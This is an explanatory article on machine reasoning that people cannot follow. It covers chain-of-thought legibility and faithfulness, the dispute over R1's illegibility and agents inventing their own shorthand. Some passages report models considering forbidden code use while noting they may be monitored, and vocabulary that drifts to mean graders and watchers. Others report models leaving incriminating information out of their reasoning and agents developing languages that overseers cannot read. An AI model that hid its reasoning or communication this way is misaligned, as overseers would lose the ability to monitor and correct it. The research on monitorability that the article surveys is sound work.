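# Machine reasoning that people cannot follow, and why human comprehensibility is a separate standard

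## What a machine's reasoning is, and four things to ask of it

Machine reasoning is the work a computer system does between receiving a problem and giving an answer. It may consist of sentences, arithmetic on billions of numbers, or code that no person will ever read. In any of these forms, it can reliably lead to right answers, whether or not a person can follow it. In mathematics, for example, computer checks confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out) that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's language model Claude in November 2026. Torres (2026) reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof came as some 17 million lines of code, with no readable paper.

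Whether reasoning can work for a machine and still fail for a person depends on where we look for the reasoning and what we ask of it.

### Where the reasoning is

A machine's reasoning can be in the numbers inside a network, the notes a model writes for itself, the explanation it gives a user, the messages between models, or a formal proof.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in all the text so far, runs it through a long series of calculations and puts out one more token. That token goes on the end, and the whole procedure starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

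S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

where S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means "joined to". The numbers that the network computes in the course of a round are its activations. They carry no information into the next round that the model could not work out again from the text, so over a long problem the text has to do the remembering.

Language models do better on hard problems when they write before they answer, because each round allows only so much calculation and written intermediate results let the next round build on the last. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each loss. That person would take notes, but the notes would leave out whatever fitted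 into a single ten-second stretch, and they might well be in abbreviations that nobody else could read.

The final explanation a user sees is a separate text from the chain of thought, and often it is all the user sees. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had to leave GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* because the companies' APIs supply only summaries of those models' reasoning.

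Models also work in teams, as agents that can run code, use tools and write to one another, so some of their reasoning is in the messages. These messages can drift far from English. In experiments reported in *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), agents that had to coordinate under pressure developed a language that people could not understand.

A formal proof is a proof written so that a computer program can check every step. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that mathematicians widely use for this. The checker starts from a handful of axioms and tests whether the rules of logic permit each step, given what the proof has already established. If any step breaks the rules, the proof fails. The result does not depend on which steps contain the main idea and which are bookkeeping.

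None of this requires the reasoning to be readable, and neither does the usual training, reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. For a mathematics problem, the model makes many attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely to recur. Roytburg and colleagues point out that this shapes the chain of thought largely for one purpose, a correct final answer. A chain that rambles or skips steps gets the same reward as a clear one if both end in the same number. The loss of legibility need not be large. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning of the methods compared, but an AI judge scored it only 2.1 points below the model's starting level.

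### Correct, faithful, legible, comprehensible

Reasoning is *correct* when its conclusion is true and its steps support that conclusion. An account of reasoning is *faithful* when it matches the process that produced the answer. A text is *legible* when a reader can make out its words and steps. Reasoning is *comprehensible* when a given reader can understand why its steps lead to the conclusion and can use that understanding, for example to find a mistake or to solve the next problem unaided.

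Researchers have not always kept faithfulness separate from correctness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an account faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. By this definition, a model that reasons badly can still describe its reasoning faithfully. But the 2025 version of the paper included correct procedure in the definition, and the 2026 version still lists sound procedure among four conditions it describes as jointly necessary. It is better to leave correctness out, because someone auditing a model most needs a faithful record of its mistakes.

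A faithful account need not contain everything. A reply to the 2025 version, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argues that a written explanation compresses the process behind it, so an omission may show that the account is incomplete without showing that it is false. Its practical standard for enough detail is whether an outside observer could use the account to reproduce the model's prediction. Barez and colleagues now also accept that a chain of thought need not put every internal computation into words, but the two sides still disagree about which omissions matter. If a hint in the question decided the answer and the chain never mentions it, Barez and colleagues treat the omission as a failure of faithfulness, whereas under the reply's approach, one would first check whether the account was merely incomplete.

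Legibility is easier to measure, though Roytburg and colleagues complain that papers define it inconsistently. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, chose it partly because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. They had an AI judge score the legibility of chains of thought from 0 to 4. A chain can get the top score even when the reasoning is confused or wrong, if a person can follow it. They separately scored what they call coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the steps that someone with the user's level of expertise would need to reach the same answer.

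Of the four properties, only comprehensibility depends much on who is reading. A valid proof is valid for everybody, and whether an account matches the process behind it doesn't depend on the audience. Legibility depends partly on language, since a perfectly clear chain in Chinese scores 0 on the scale of Emmons and colleagues if the question was in English, but it depends on little else about the reader. Comprehensibility also depends on what the reader already knows. Coverage partly does too, because it refers to expertise.

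### One multiplication, four reports

Suppose that a system has to multiply 17 by 24. It works out that twenty-five 17s are 425, takes one 17 away, and gets 408:

17 × 24 = 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408

It could report this by writing out those steps. It could leave a private note, "q25−q", where q is 17. It could write "240 + 168 = 408", the way many people would do the multiplication, since ten 24s are 240 and seven 24s are 168. Or it could supply only a certificate from a checker that everyone trusts, stating that 408 is right.

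| Report | Correct? | Faithful? | Legible? | Comprehensible to an adult who knows school arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steps written out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "q25−q" | Yes, once decoded | Yes | No | Not without the key |
| "240 + 168 = 408" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as a reason why the answer is 408 |
| Bare certificate | True conclusion, no steps to judge | Gives no account of the process | The verdict is, but there are no steps | No |

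The written steps have all four properties, at least for that adult. They are faithful even though they leave out how the system got 425, which it might have remembered or calculated. A child who can add and subtract but has never seen the trick can read every symbol in the same steps and still have no idea why the system subtracts 17 at the end. The child only needs to be told that twenty-five 17s is one 17 too many.

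A good test of whether the adult has understood is to ask for 17 × 26. Someone who understands the written steps can add 17 to 425 instead of subtracting it and quickly get 442, while someone who has only the certificate must start from scratch.

Only the notation makes "q25−q" hard to follow. On the scales of Emmons and colleagues, such a note would score low for legibility but could still get full marks for coverage, because their rules credit any steps that an expert would find after decoding the text. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, models invented such compact notations for their own reasoning, and the method kept those that gave correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people could read them.

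A code doesn't have to look like one, either. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program adds 10 to every number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still reports 42. The same method would turn the end of the multiplication into "435 − 27 = 418". Anyone checking that line would mark it as a mistake, even though it would accurately record a correct calculation.

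The report "240 + 168 = 408" has the opposite fault. It correctly explains why 17 × 24 is 408, but it isn't what the system did. Barez and colleagues give a real example from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which handled "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying.

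The unfaithful report is good enough for learning arithmetic, but it is misleading for anyone trying to predict or repair the system. If the system had stored 17 × 25 as 415, it would answer 398. An engineer relying on the usual explanation would check 240 and 168, find both correct, and never look at the number that caused the error. In the toy example, everyone knows which report is unfaithful because the example includes the true process. With a real model, somebody has to find out whether a report is faithful, and reading the explanation is not enough to determine that.

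### What "makes sense to the machine" can mean

When people say that a piece of text makes sense to a machine but not to them, they can mean at least three things that researchers can test from outside. They need not be claiming that the machine has an inner experience of understanding.

The weakest is that the text changes the machine's answers. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this one step at a time. They cut a chain of thought just before a given step, had the model finish it from there (fifty times, in their main experiments), and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference is what reinforcement learning researchers call the step's advantage:

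A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text s, and Q(s, a) is the chance once step a has been added. In one chain, on a competition geometry problem, the model twice wondered, in nearly the same words, whether it had made an error. The earlier remark made no difference, while the later one, which turned up a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, though the two look equally important on the page. An advantage of zero doesn't prove that a step is empty, since the answer may already have been settled when the step came. A large advantage doesn't prove that the step worked through its English meaning. For example, the Catalan program doesn't work without its 52, but a person who read it as fifty-two would be wrong.

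A more demanding requirement is that another system can act on the text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro compress ten long passages into a mixture of languages, symbols and emoji. They then asked readers of the original and compressed versions three multiple-choice questions about each passage. University students did worse on the compressed text, while Gemini stayed accurate. The test was small, and the same model both compressed the passages and read them. Zhu and colleagues say they are measuring what a model can recover from a text, and do not claim that it understands the text as a human does.

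Their comparisons between models are more informative, because there one model had to use text that another had compressed. On 214 questions, DeepSeek's model scored 94% with the original passages and 90% with versions compressed by GPT-5.4, but only 70% with versions compressed by Kimi. Some of that gap may come from how much each model compressed the passages. Still, it seems that we need to specify which system can use a text, much as we need to specify who can comprehend it. Roytburg and colleagues tested a related ability by giving weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and checking whether they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve reasoning models but ranked eleventh in how much its reasoning helped the weaker ones.

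Finally, the phrase can mean that a checker accepts the text. This is the strictest of the three meanings about correctness, and it involves no reader. The check is also easy to repeat. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran that proof through a second, independently written checking program as well as Lean's own. But a checker accepts any valid route. It would pass 17 × 24 = 408 by way of 425, by way of 240 and 168, or after adding twenty-four 17s one at a time.

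## Written reasoning that readers cannot follow

Because a chain of thought consists of words, it is usually the easiest kind of machine reasoning to read, even when it is thousands of words long. But several reasoning models also write passages that people can't understand, or that seem to make sense but mean something else. Researchers disagree about how common these passages are, whether they help the model, and why they appear.

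### What the odd text looks like

The best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its chains of thought tend to begin in clipped but readable English, then fill with a few recurring words, including "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "parted". The worst stretches are strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Schoen and colleagues, who studied deceptive behaviour in o3 in 2025, found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in its reasoning as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common when the model answered science questions than in the tests of deception, so they are unlikely to be a code for discussing misbehaviour.

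Much of o3's odd prose is milder than that. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) includes excerpts from a version of o3 late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one, the model has instructions not to use code and considers running some anyway inside its private reasoning. The excerpt includes the phrase "using code to compute is parted of conversation", which is nearly normal English if "parted" is read as "part", and mentions that someone may be monitoring. Another excerpt refers to "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)", where the words in brackets add no meaning that a reader can identify.

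Readers can easily miss an ordinary word used in a new sense, because it doesn't look wrong the way "makes illusions" does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through successive saved versions of o3. The model rarely used them early in training. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be grading or monitoring it, outside the story of the task. The researchers had to read extensively by hand to spot this. In a similar case, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes credited a test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, a real AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

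This gradual change in what a model uses a word to mean is called semantic drift. The counts may overstate it slightly. Over the same period, o3 came to reason more about oversight in general, so "scoreboard" would have referred to oversight more often even if its range of meanings had stayed the same.

Language mixing is easier to count. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of readable reasoning, and the model switched languages partway through its reasoning and repeated itself. DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the successor, R1. The clearest figures for OpenAI's models are in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, from February 2026. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin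 script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, so a bilingual reader could have followed many of them. They were more frequent where the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Counting by script misses words from Latin-script languages such as Spanish and French, so the true rate of mixing could be higher.

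Automatic measures catch some of these oddities much better than others. Roytburg and colleagues score how repetitive a chain is by comparing each step with everything before it:

Redundancy(s<sub>i</sub>) = max<sub>j<i</sub> sim(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>)

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the i-th step, and sim is how similar two steps are after a program has turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A loop scores close to the maximum, but a word whose meaning has drifted, such as "scoreboard", scores like any other word. The AI judge that Emmons and colleagues use is told to imagine a reader with no outside tools, so it marks down a stray Chinese word that a program could easily translate. The same judge would probably pass "the watchers may check this" as plain English. This is the wrong way round for anyone monitoring a model, because a reader can easily spot the Chinese word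 but not the unusual use of "watchers".

The 2026 system cards, which companies publish to report on a model's testing when they release it, describe compressed reasoning more than gibberish. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card described the reasoning text of Mythos 5, the less restricted form of the same model, as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* quotes a passage in which Anthropic also reported some increase in illegible thinking in Claude Sonnet 5. That model's reasoning was rarely inscrutable, but it was occasionally too compressed to follow easily.

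By September the two companies were writing about a different problem, which was how much control models have over what they write in their chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it had more of this control and was less likely to include incriminating information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a similar finding about control, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A chain of thought can be clear and still leave out incriminating information, so clearer prose would not fix this failure of faithfulness.

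### Jose's study and the re-run

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to measure how illegible the reasoning of 14 models was. The questions for R1 came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. Jose took three chains of thought for each of 100 questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score their illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text.

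R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 averaged 4.30 and QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 3.78. These three often drifted into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave a perfectly coherent final answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not have known. Claude models were notably more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions led to less legible text. Jose concluded that people might lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning when they most needed it.

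To test whether the illegible text mattered, Jose cut off the reasoning chains where they crossed a threshold of illegibility and made the model answer using only the text before that point. Accuracy fell by 53%.

The main criticism came in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by a pseudonymous writer on AI, nostalgebraist. Anyone can run R1, because DeepSeek released its weights. Jose had used a service that passes requests on to various hosting companies, and one of them, Targon, had handled every request in the main R1 experiment. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's chains were long but fluent, and the published examples looked like the output of a badly configured server, with tokens that seemed to be picked almost at random. So nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita.

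| | Jose's run (Targon) | Re-run (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The paper reported that 29.4% of chains were highly illegible. Although nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from Jose's files, the share is well above zero by either count. The three worst chains in the re-run scored 5, and the judge criticized them for things like convoluted chemical names and repetitive explanations.

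The accuracy figures matter more here than the legibility scores. Both hosts seem to have used the same compressed weights, so the legibility scores alone would not settle which one was running R1 properly. Novita's version was more legible and also more accurate. Of Targon's 60 highly illegible chains, 42 led to wrong answers. On the questions where Targon's chains averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

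Jose found this convincing. He accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. He said he should have tested each host's accuracy first. He also mentioned other feedback that the judge had rated some legible chains as very hard to follow, but he thought this was a smaller problem.

The R1 figures are therefore best discarded, and the R1-Zero figures are doubtful until somebody checks that model's hosting too. Jose thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident. He still defends the finding that models get some use out of their illegible reasoning.

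### Whether the odd text does any work

The cut removed the gibberish and everything that would have come after it, and it forced the model to answer early. The model therefore lost rounds of calculation as well as words, so the 53% fall doesn't prove that the gibberish was helping.

Whether the odd text helps depends on whether it is compared with stopping, with the same number of meaningless dots, or with plain English. Jose's cut compares it only with stopping. The re-run is closer to a comparison with plain English, and the odd text did worse. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run had shown only this, but suspected that Targon's gibberish was no better than stopping either. Jose replied that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than legible reasoning the model could have produced, and that this would be worrying enough. He had also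 drawn 100 chains for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness. On many individual questions, the legible chains did better or worse than the illegible ones, but the differences roughly cancelled out.

In 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small models on artificial problems that the models could solve after writing a row of dots, but not when they had to answer at once. The dots carried no information, but they gave the network more places to calculate before it answered. The models learned to use the dots only with difficulty and with specially designed training, so the result is no reason to expect that any filler will help any model.

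Written reasoning can also help a model when it is irrelevant to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on problems with worked solutions in which a program could check every step. They trained other models on the same problems and correct answers, but with irrelevant steps, much like teaching a pupil that 17 × 24 is 408 by showing the working for 31 × 12. The models trained on irrelevant steps did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and did better on problems unlike those in training.

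Even models trained only on valid steps sometimes wrote invalid ones before reaching a correct answer. Reinforcement learning helped the models get more answers right but did not make their steps more valid. The length of the written reasoning was also a poor indicator of how much computation a problem needed.

Jose's 53% and the success of irrelevant working could both occur in the same model, because a model that has learned to write before answering may do badly if someone cuts the writing short, whatever its content. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues go further and argue that calling this text "thoughts" is dangerous because the name implies that the tokens resemble the steps a person would take.

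This is a fair warning against inferring too much from how a chain looks, but it doesn't mean that the content never matters. The models in *Beyond Semantics* learned only from the researchers' examples, whereas a large language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it starts to reason, and it can use the meanings of its words. In the geometry problem that Du and colleagues examined, the remark that made a difference was the one that pointed out a wrong sign.

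The difficulty of the problem also matters. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes work by Weiyan Shi and others in which removing half of a reasoning trace barely hurt performance. Strong models can now do a good deal without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks Astra can complete half the time without it would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. On easier tasks, an odd passage may look useless only because the model didn't need to write anything. A good test would use problems that the model fails without writing, and would replace the odd passage with dots in some runs and with a plain paraphrase in others. If the paraphrase works as well as the original and the dots do not, the passage carried meaning that could have been written readably. Schoen points out that in Jose's study, paraphrasing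 the illegible parts recovered the lost accuracy in some cases.

### Why a model might write this way

Loops, foreign words and drifted vocabulary could have separate causes, even when they appear in the same chain of reasoning.

One explanation is that the model has found a more efficient way to write. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* quotes a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that you can tell reinforcement learning has gone well when models stop using English in their chains of thought. If odd text is an efficient shorthand, a full translation into English should be longer, and a model that must write plain English within the same number of tokens should make more mistakes. Anthropic's descriptions of dense, compressed reasoning fit this explanation quite well, but the loops do not. In one transcript that came up in the LessWrong debate, a model wrote the same fourteen-word phrase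 fourteen times, which an efficient shorthand probably wouldn't need. Even text that looks compressed may be poorly compressed, because a model that has read many people's notes can imitate their look without gaining much from it.

Semantic drift can happen even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the answer regardless of the words used to reach it, so if a model starts to write "scoreboard" for whatever grades it and still solves the problem, nothing in training corrects the usage. The next round of training then builds on chains that contain it. One researcher who has read o3's chains from this stage compares them to hasty notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that has changed over the years until nobody else could read it.

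If drift is the cause, meanings should shift gradually from one saved version to the next, the shifts should differ between separate training runs, and replacing an odd word with the ordinary one should not affect accuracy. It would be evidence against drift if unrelated models used the same odd words, or if restoring the ordinary word made a model perform worse. Some sceptics doubt that drift can go far in practice, because developers alternate reinforcement learning with further training on selected text, which should pull the vocabulary back towards normal.

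Reinforcement learning can also produce useless habits, because it gives credit to a whole attempt, including the words that contributed nothing. Suppose a model writes "illusions" in half of its attempts and the word makes no difference. In a batch of ten successes and ten failures, the word might by chance appear in seven successes and three failures, and training would then make it more common. These chance effects should average out to zero over very many batches, but they may not cancel exactly in any one training run. If a habit has become common by luck, nothing in training makes it less common again unless the developers penalise length.

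If this account is right, removing the habitual words should do no harm as long as the model has the same number of tokens to work with, and a penalty on length should make the habit fade. The same words should also appear whatever the problem is about, which is roughly how o3 uses "overshadow". Jose's 53% figure would be evidence against the account if it held up in a comparison with filler dots.

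Training that comes after the main reinforcement learning can also damage a chain of thought. According to Schoen, the extreme repetition in o3 arose almost entirely in its later safety training, when OpenAI trained the model on written examples of reasoning about its rules. Schoen had not expected this. If this account is right, the loops should be missing from versions saved before that stage and should appear soon after it begins. Equally bad loops in the earlier versions would refute it. The safety training does not explain the vocabulary, because the excerpts with "parted" and "makes illusions" come from before it.

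A still simpler explanation, unrelated to training, is a badly configured server. If this is the cause, the same weights should produce gibberish on one host and clear prose on another, and the gibberish should come with worse answers. nostalgebraist found both for R1.

Jose also considered steganography, which is hiding a message inside text that looks innocent. Obvious nonsense would be a bad place to hide a message because it draws attention, and OpenAI reported no evidence of steganographic reasoning in GPT-6 Astra.

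### Whether illegibility is the default

In 2026, writers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, argued at length about these explanations. Schoen argued that reinforcement learning on final answers will by default make chains of thought harder for people to follow. The writers nostalgebraist and 1a3orn disagreed. They thought o3 was an unusual model whose style reflected the details of how OpenAI had trained it.

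Schoen argues that without some countermeasure, the meanings of words will drift far enough to interfere with monitoring. Schoen does not claim that models will invent a new language or fall into loops. As evidence, Schoen cites the changes in o3's vocabulary during training, and R1-Zero, which was so hard to read that DeepSeek changed its method. Schoen thinks that easy countermeasures probably exist, but doubts that companies will apply them carefully.

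Most other reasoning models write recognisable English, which is evidence against the view that o3's style is the natural result of reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, these models come from many companies, and some are more capable than o3 or were probably trained with much more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the natural result, surely another company would have ended up with it by following a simple recipe and not caring much about legibility. Later OpenAI models write similar chains, but 1a3orn thinks they add little support for that view. OpenAI probably trained them partly on o3's reasoning, so counting them separately would count the same accident several times. Both writers think the outcome depends heavily on where the model starts, so a model that begins reinforcement learning with a clear style may keep it.

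Schoen replies that the legible models prove little, since their developers may have trained the chains to be readable. There is good reason to suspect this of Anthropic, which has said that it used to train directly on chains of thought and that later models learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. Some of the training was also accidental. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that the AI graders assigning rewards in some training runs could see the chains of thought, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake with models including Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that sees a chain may reward chains that read well, even if nobody asked it to.

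But it is hard to see what could count against Schoen's view if an illegible model supports it and a legible one only shows that its developer must have intervened. This was nostalgebraist's main complaint, and it is a good one, especially since the best-documented intervention, the safety training of o3, seems to have made the text less clear. Schoen answers that training a model to imitate written examples and rewarding chains that look good are different kinds of pressure and can be expected to have different effects. That is reasonable, but it also means that knowing a developer intervened is not enough to predict clearer text.

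R1-Zero is the most useful case in the dispute, because it comes from another company and because DeepSeek trained it without the usual examples of readable reasoning. nostalgebraist played down its importance, arguing that DeepSeek's countermeasures could not have mattered much because R1-Zero scored only slightly worse than R1 in Jose's results (4.59 against 4.30). The re-run undercuts that argument, because R1 scores about 2.3 with a working host and nobody has a comparable figure for R1-Zero.

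R1-Zero and o3 show that rewarding correct answers does not, on its own, keep a chain of thought readable, but two cases are too few to show that it usually makes the chain unreadable. A fairer test would train several starting models, each more than once, with rewards for correct answers only and no grader seeing the chains, and would track how the meanings of words change from one saved version to the next. Drift in nearly all the runs would support Schoen, while drift only with certain starting models would favor the view of nostalgebraist and 1a3orn.

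The disagreement affects how to react when a company's new model suddenly writes its chain of thought in clean, pleasant English. To nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, the change may just mean that the company has fixed a fault in its training. Schoen would first want to know whether the company had trained the chain of thought to look that way, since a model trained like this can learn to leave things out of it.

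## Shorthand that AI agents develop among themselves

Researchers can't easily tell whether an odd passage in a chain of thought means anything, because the model that wrote it is also its only reader and may benefit just from having more room to calculate. Messages between agents are easier to judge. If one agent has information that another needs, and the second agent then acts correctly, the message must have carried that information, even if a person can't read it. A row of dots that gave the second agent more room to calculate still couldn't convey what the first had seen.

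Suppose an agent has to choose one of eight treatments for a patient. The right one changes at random from round to round, and only the agent's partner can see the symptoms. An agent that guessed would be right one time in eight, and would get ten in a row right about once in a billion attempts. Researchers could make the test stricter by sometimes swapping in a message from another round:

Δ = P(right treatment | the real message) − P(right treatment | a swapped message)

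If Δ is close to zero, the agent is getting its answers from somewhere other than the message. If the two agents communicate perfectly, Δ is 7/8, because the swapped message is still right by chance one time in eight. The calculation does not depend on whether a person can read the messages.

Agents can pass this test without taking a message to mean the same thing. According to *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), most studies don't check whether agents share a meaning as long as they coordinate. One agent might write "K2" to mean that the patient is humming, while the other takes it to mean that the patient is cold. If every humming patient is also cold, and the treatment is warmth, the mismatch won't cause an error until a patient hums without being cold.

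### From a sentence to "@D8fB"

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built their platform, GlossoGen, for experiments in which agents have to communicate to succeed. Three of the researchers describe the main task in *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post for Schmidt Sciences, whose programme produced the platform. A Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger is with it but does not know Veyru medicine, so the stranger rings a doctor who does. The doctor depends on the stranger to describe the Veyru's symptoms and how it responds to each treatment. If the two take too long to communicate, the Veyru gets worse.

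By default, the agents cannot run code or reach anything outside the experiment, which makes it harder for them to pass information in other ways. They begin in ordinary English and repeat the task over many rounds. Between rounds there can be a review stage, which the researchers call a postmortem, when the agents can agree on conventions for next time. The postmortem probably matters because it lets both agents switch to shorter messages at once, which is less risky than one agent doing so alone. If the doctor suddenly replaced an instruction with a symbol, the stranger might not know what to do, and the patient would suffer.

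*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents shortened an instruction from a full English sentence to five characters, "@D8fB", over several rounds. The agent that received it still understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no need to hide them.

A string like this could be an arbitrary label for a whole instruction, or each character could have its own meaning. If each instruction combined one of ten body parts, one of ten tools and one of ten strengths, someone learning the language would have to learn 1,000 arbitrary labels, but only 30 symbols and a rule about their order if each body part, tool and strength had its own symbol.

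Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the agents' languages were compositional, meaning that what a message means depends on its parts and how they are combined. The languages were also morphologically productive, so agents could build new words from existing pieces, as English speakers do when they add "-ness" to an adjective. A direct way to test for such structure is to give an agent a new combination of familiar parts. An agent that knows the parts and the rule for combining them should understand the message the first time, while one that has only memorised whole messages will not.

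The new languages depended on pressure to be efficient and access to the postmortem, and only the most capable current models could invent one. Newcomers could learn an existing language just from seeing it in use, and they took an active part in learning it. Even models too weak to invent the language could learn it, so adding a less capable agent to a team won't reliably keep the team speaking English.

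According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, people cannot understand these languages because of the ways they depart from the models' usual English. This is clearly true of someone who sees "@D8fB" with no context. But a newcomer to the team sees the language in use, and a person might learn much of the language with the same help. Schmidt Sciences lists a person's ability to take over from an agent among the things that opaque languages put at risk. To test this ability, researchers could show people the transcripts that a newcomer sees, put them in the newcomer's place and count how many rounds they need before they can follow the doctor's instructions.

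### Slang in a simulated town

The Veyru task rewards brevity, so it can't show whether agents would develop shorthand without that pressure. Emergence, a company in New York, ran a looser experiment called Emergence World. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes the platform, says the researchers wanted long runs because they expected behaviour to drift and coalitions to form only over time. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports that in the first run, individual agents had goals related to their roles but the environment as a whole had none. The agents had to act to earn the energy they needed to survive.

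The slang comes from the second run, which Emergence reported in September 2026. It had eight worlds of ten agents each and lasted 16 days. In each of seven worlds, all the agents ran on one model, and the eighth world mixed several. The agents could visit more than 34 locations, read real news and use over 120 tools. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) adds that they had a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system. Nobody asked them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, but several phrases caught on. The counts below come from Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026).

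| Phrase | What it came to mean | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers" | Your past actions are on record and will count against you | Nearly 5,000 |
| "cold read" | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| "clean null" | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |

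All four phrases are about trust or evidence. SmarterArticles suggests that agents with trust scores and a reputation to lose had more reason to develop words for trust. In the Claude world, an agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the document had survived three reviews.

The share of messages that people could not follow rose quickly in the first days. It approached 55% in the Gemini world, reached about 50% in the GPT world and passed 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world and stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds for almost the whole experiment. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

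Fernández de Lis describes these as messages that the researchers could not understand, and SmarterArticles as messages that human reviewers could not follow. Both descriptions rest on human judgement, so the figures depend on who read the messages and how much of the earlier conversation they knew. The differences between models are also less reliable than they look. Emergence ran each world only once, and the ten agents in a world influenced one another, so the Gemini figure is closer to one observation than to ten, and a second Gemini world might not develop the same habits.

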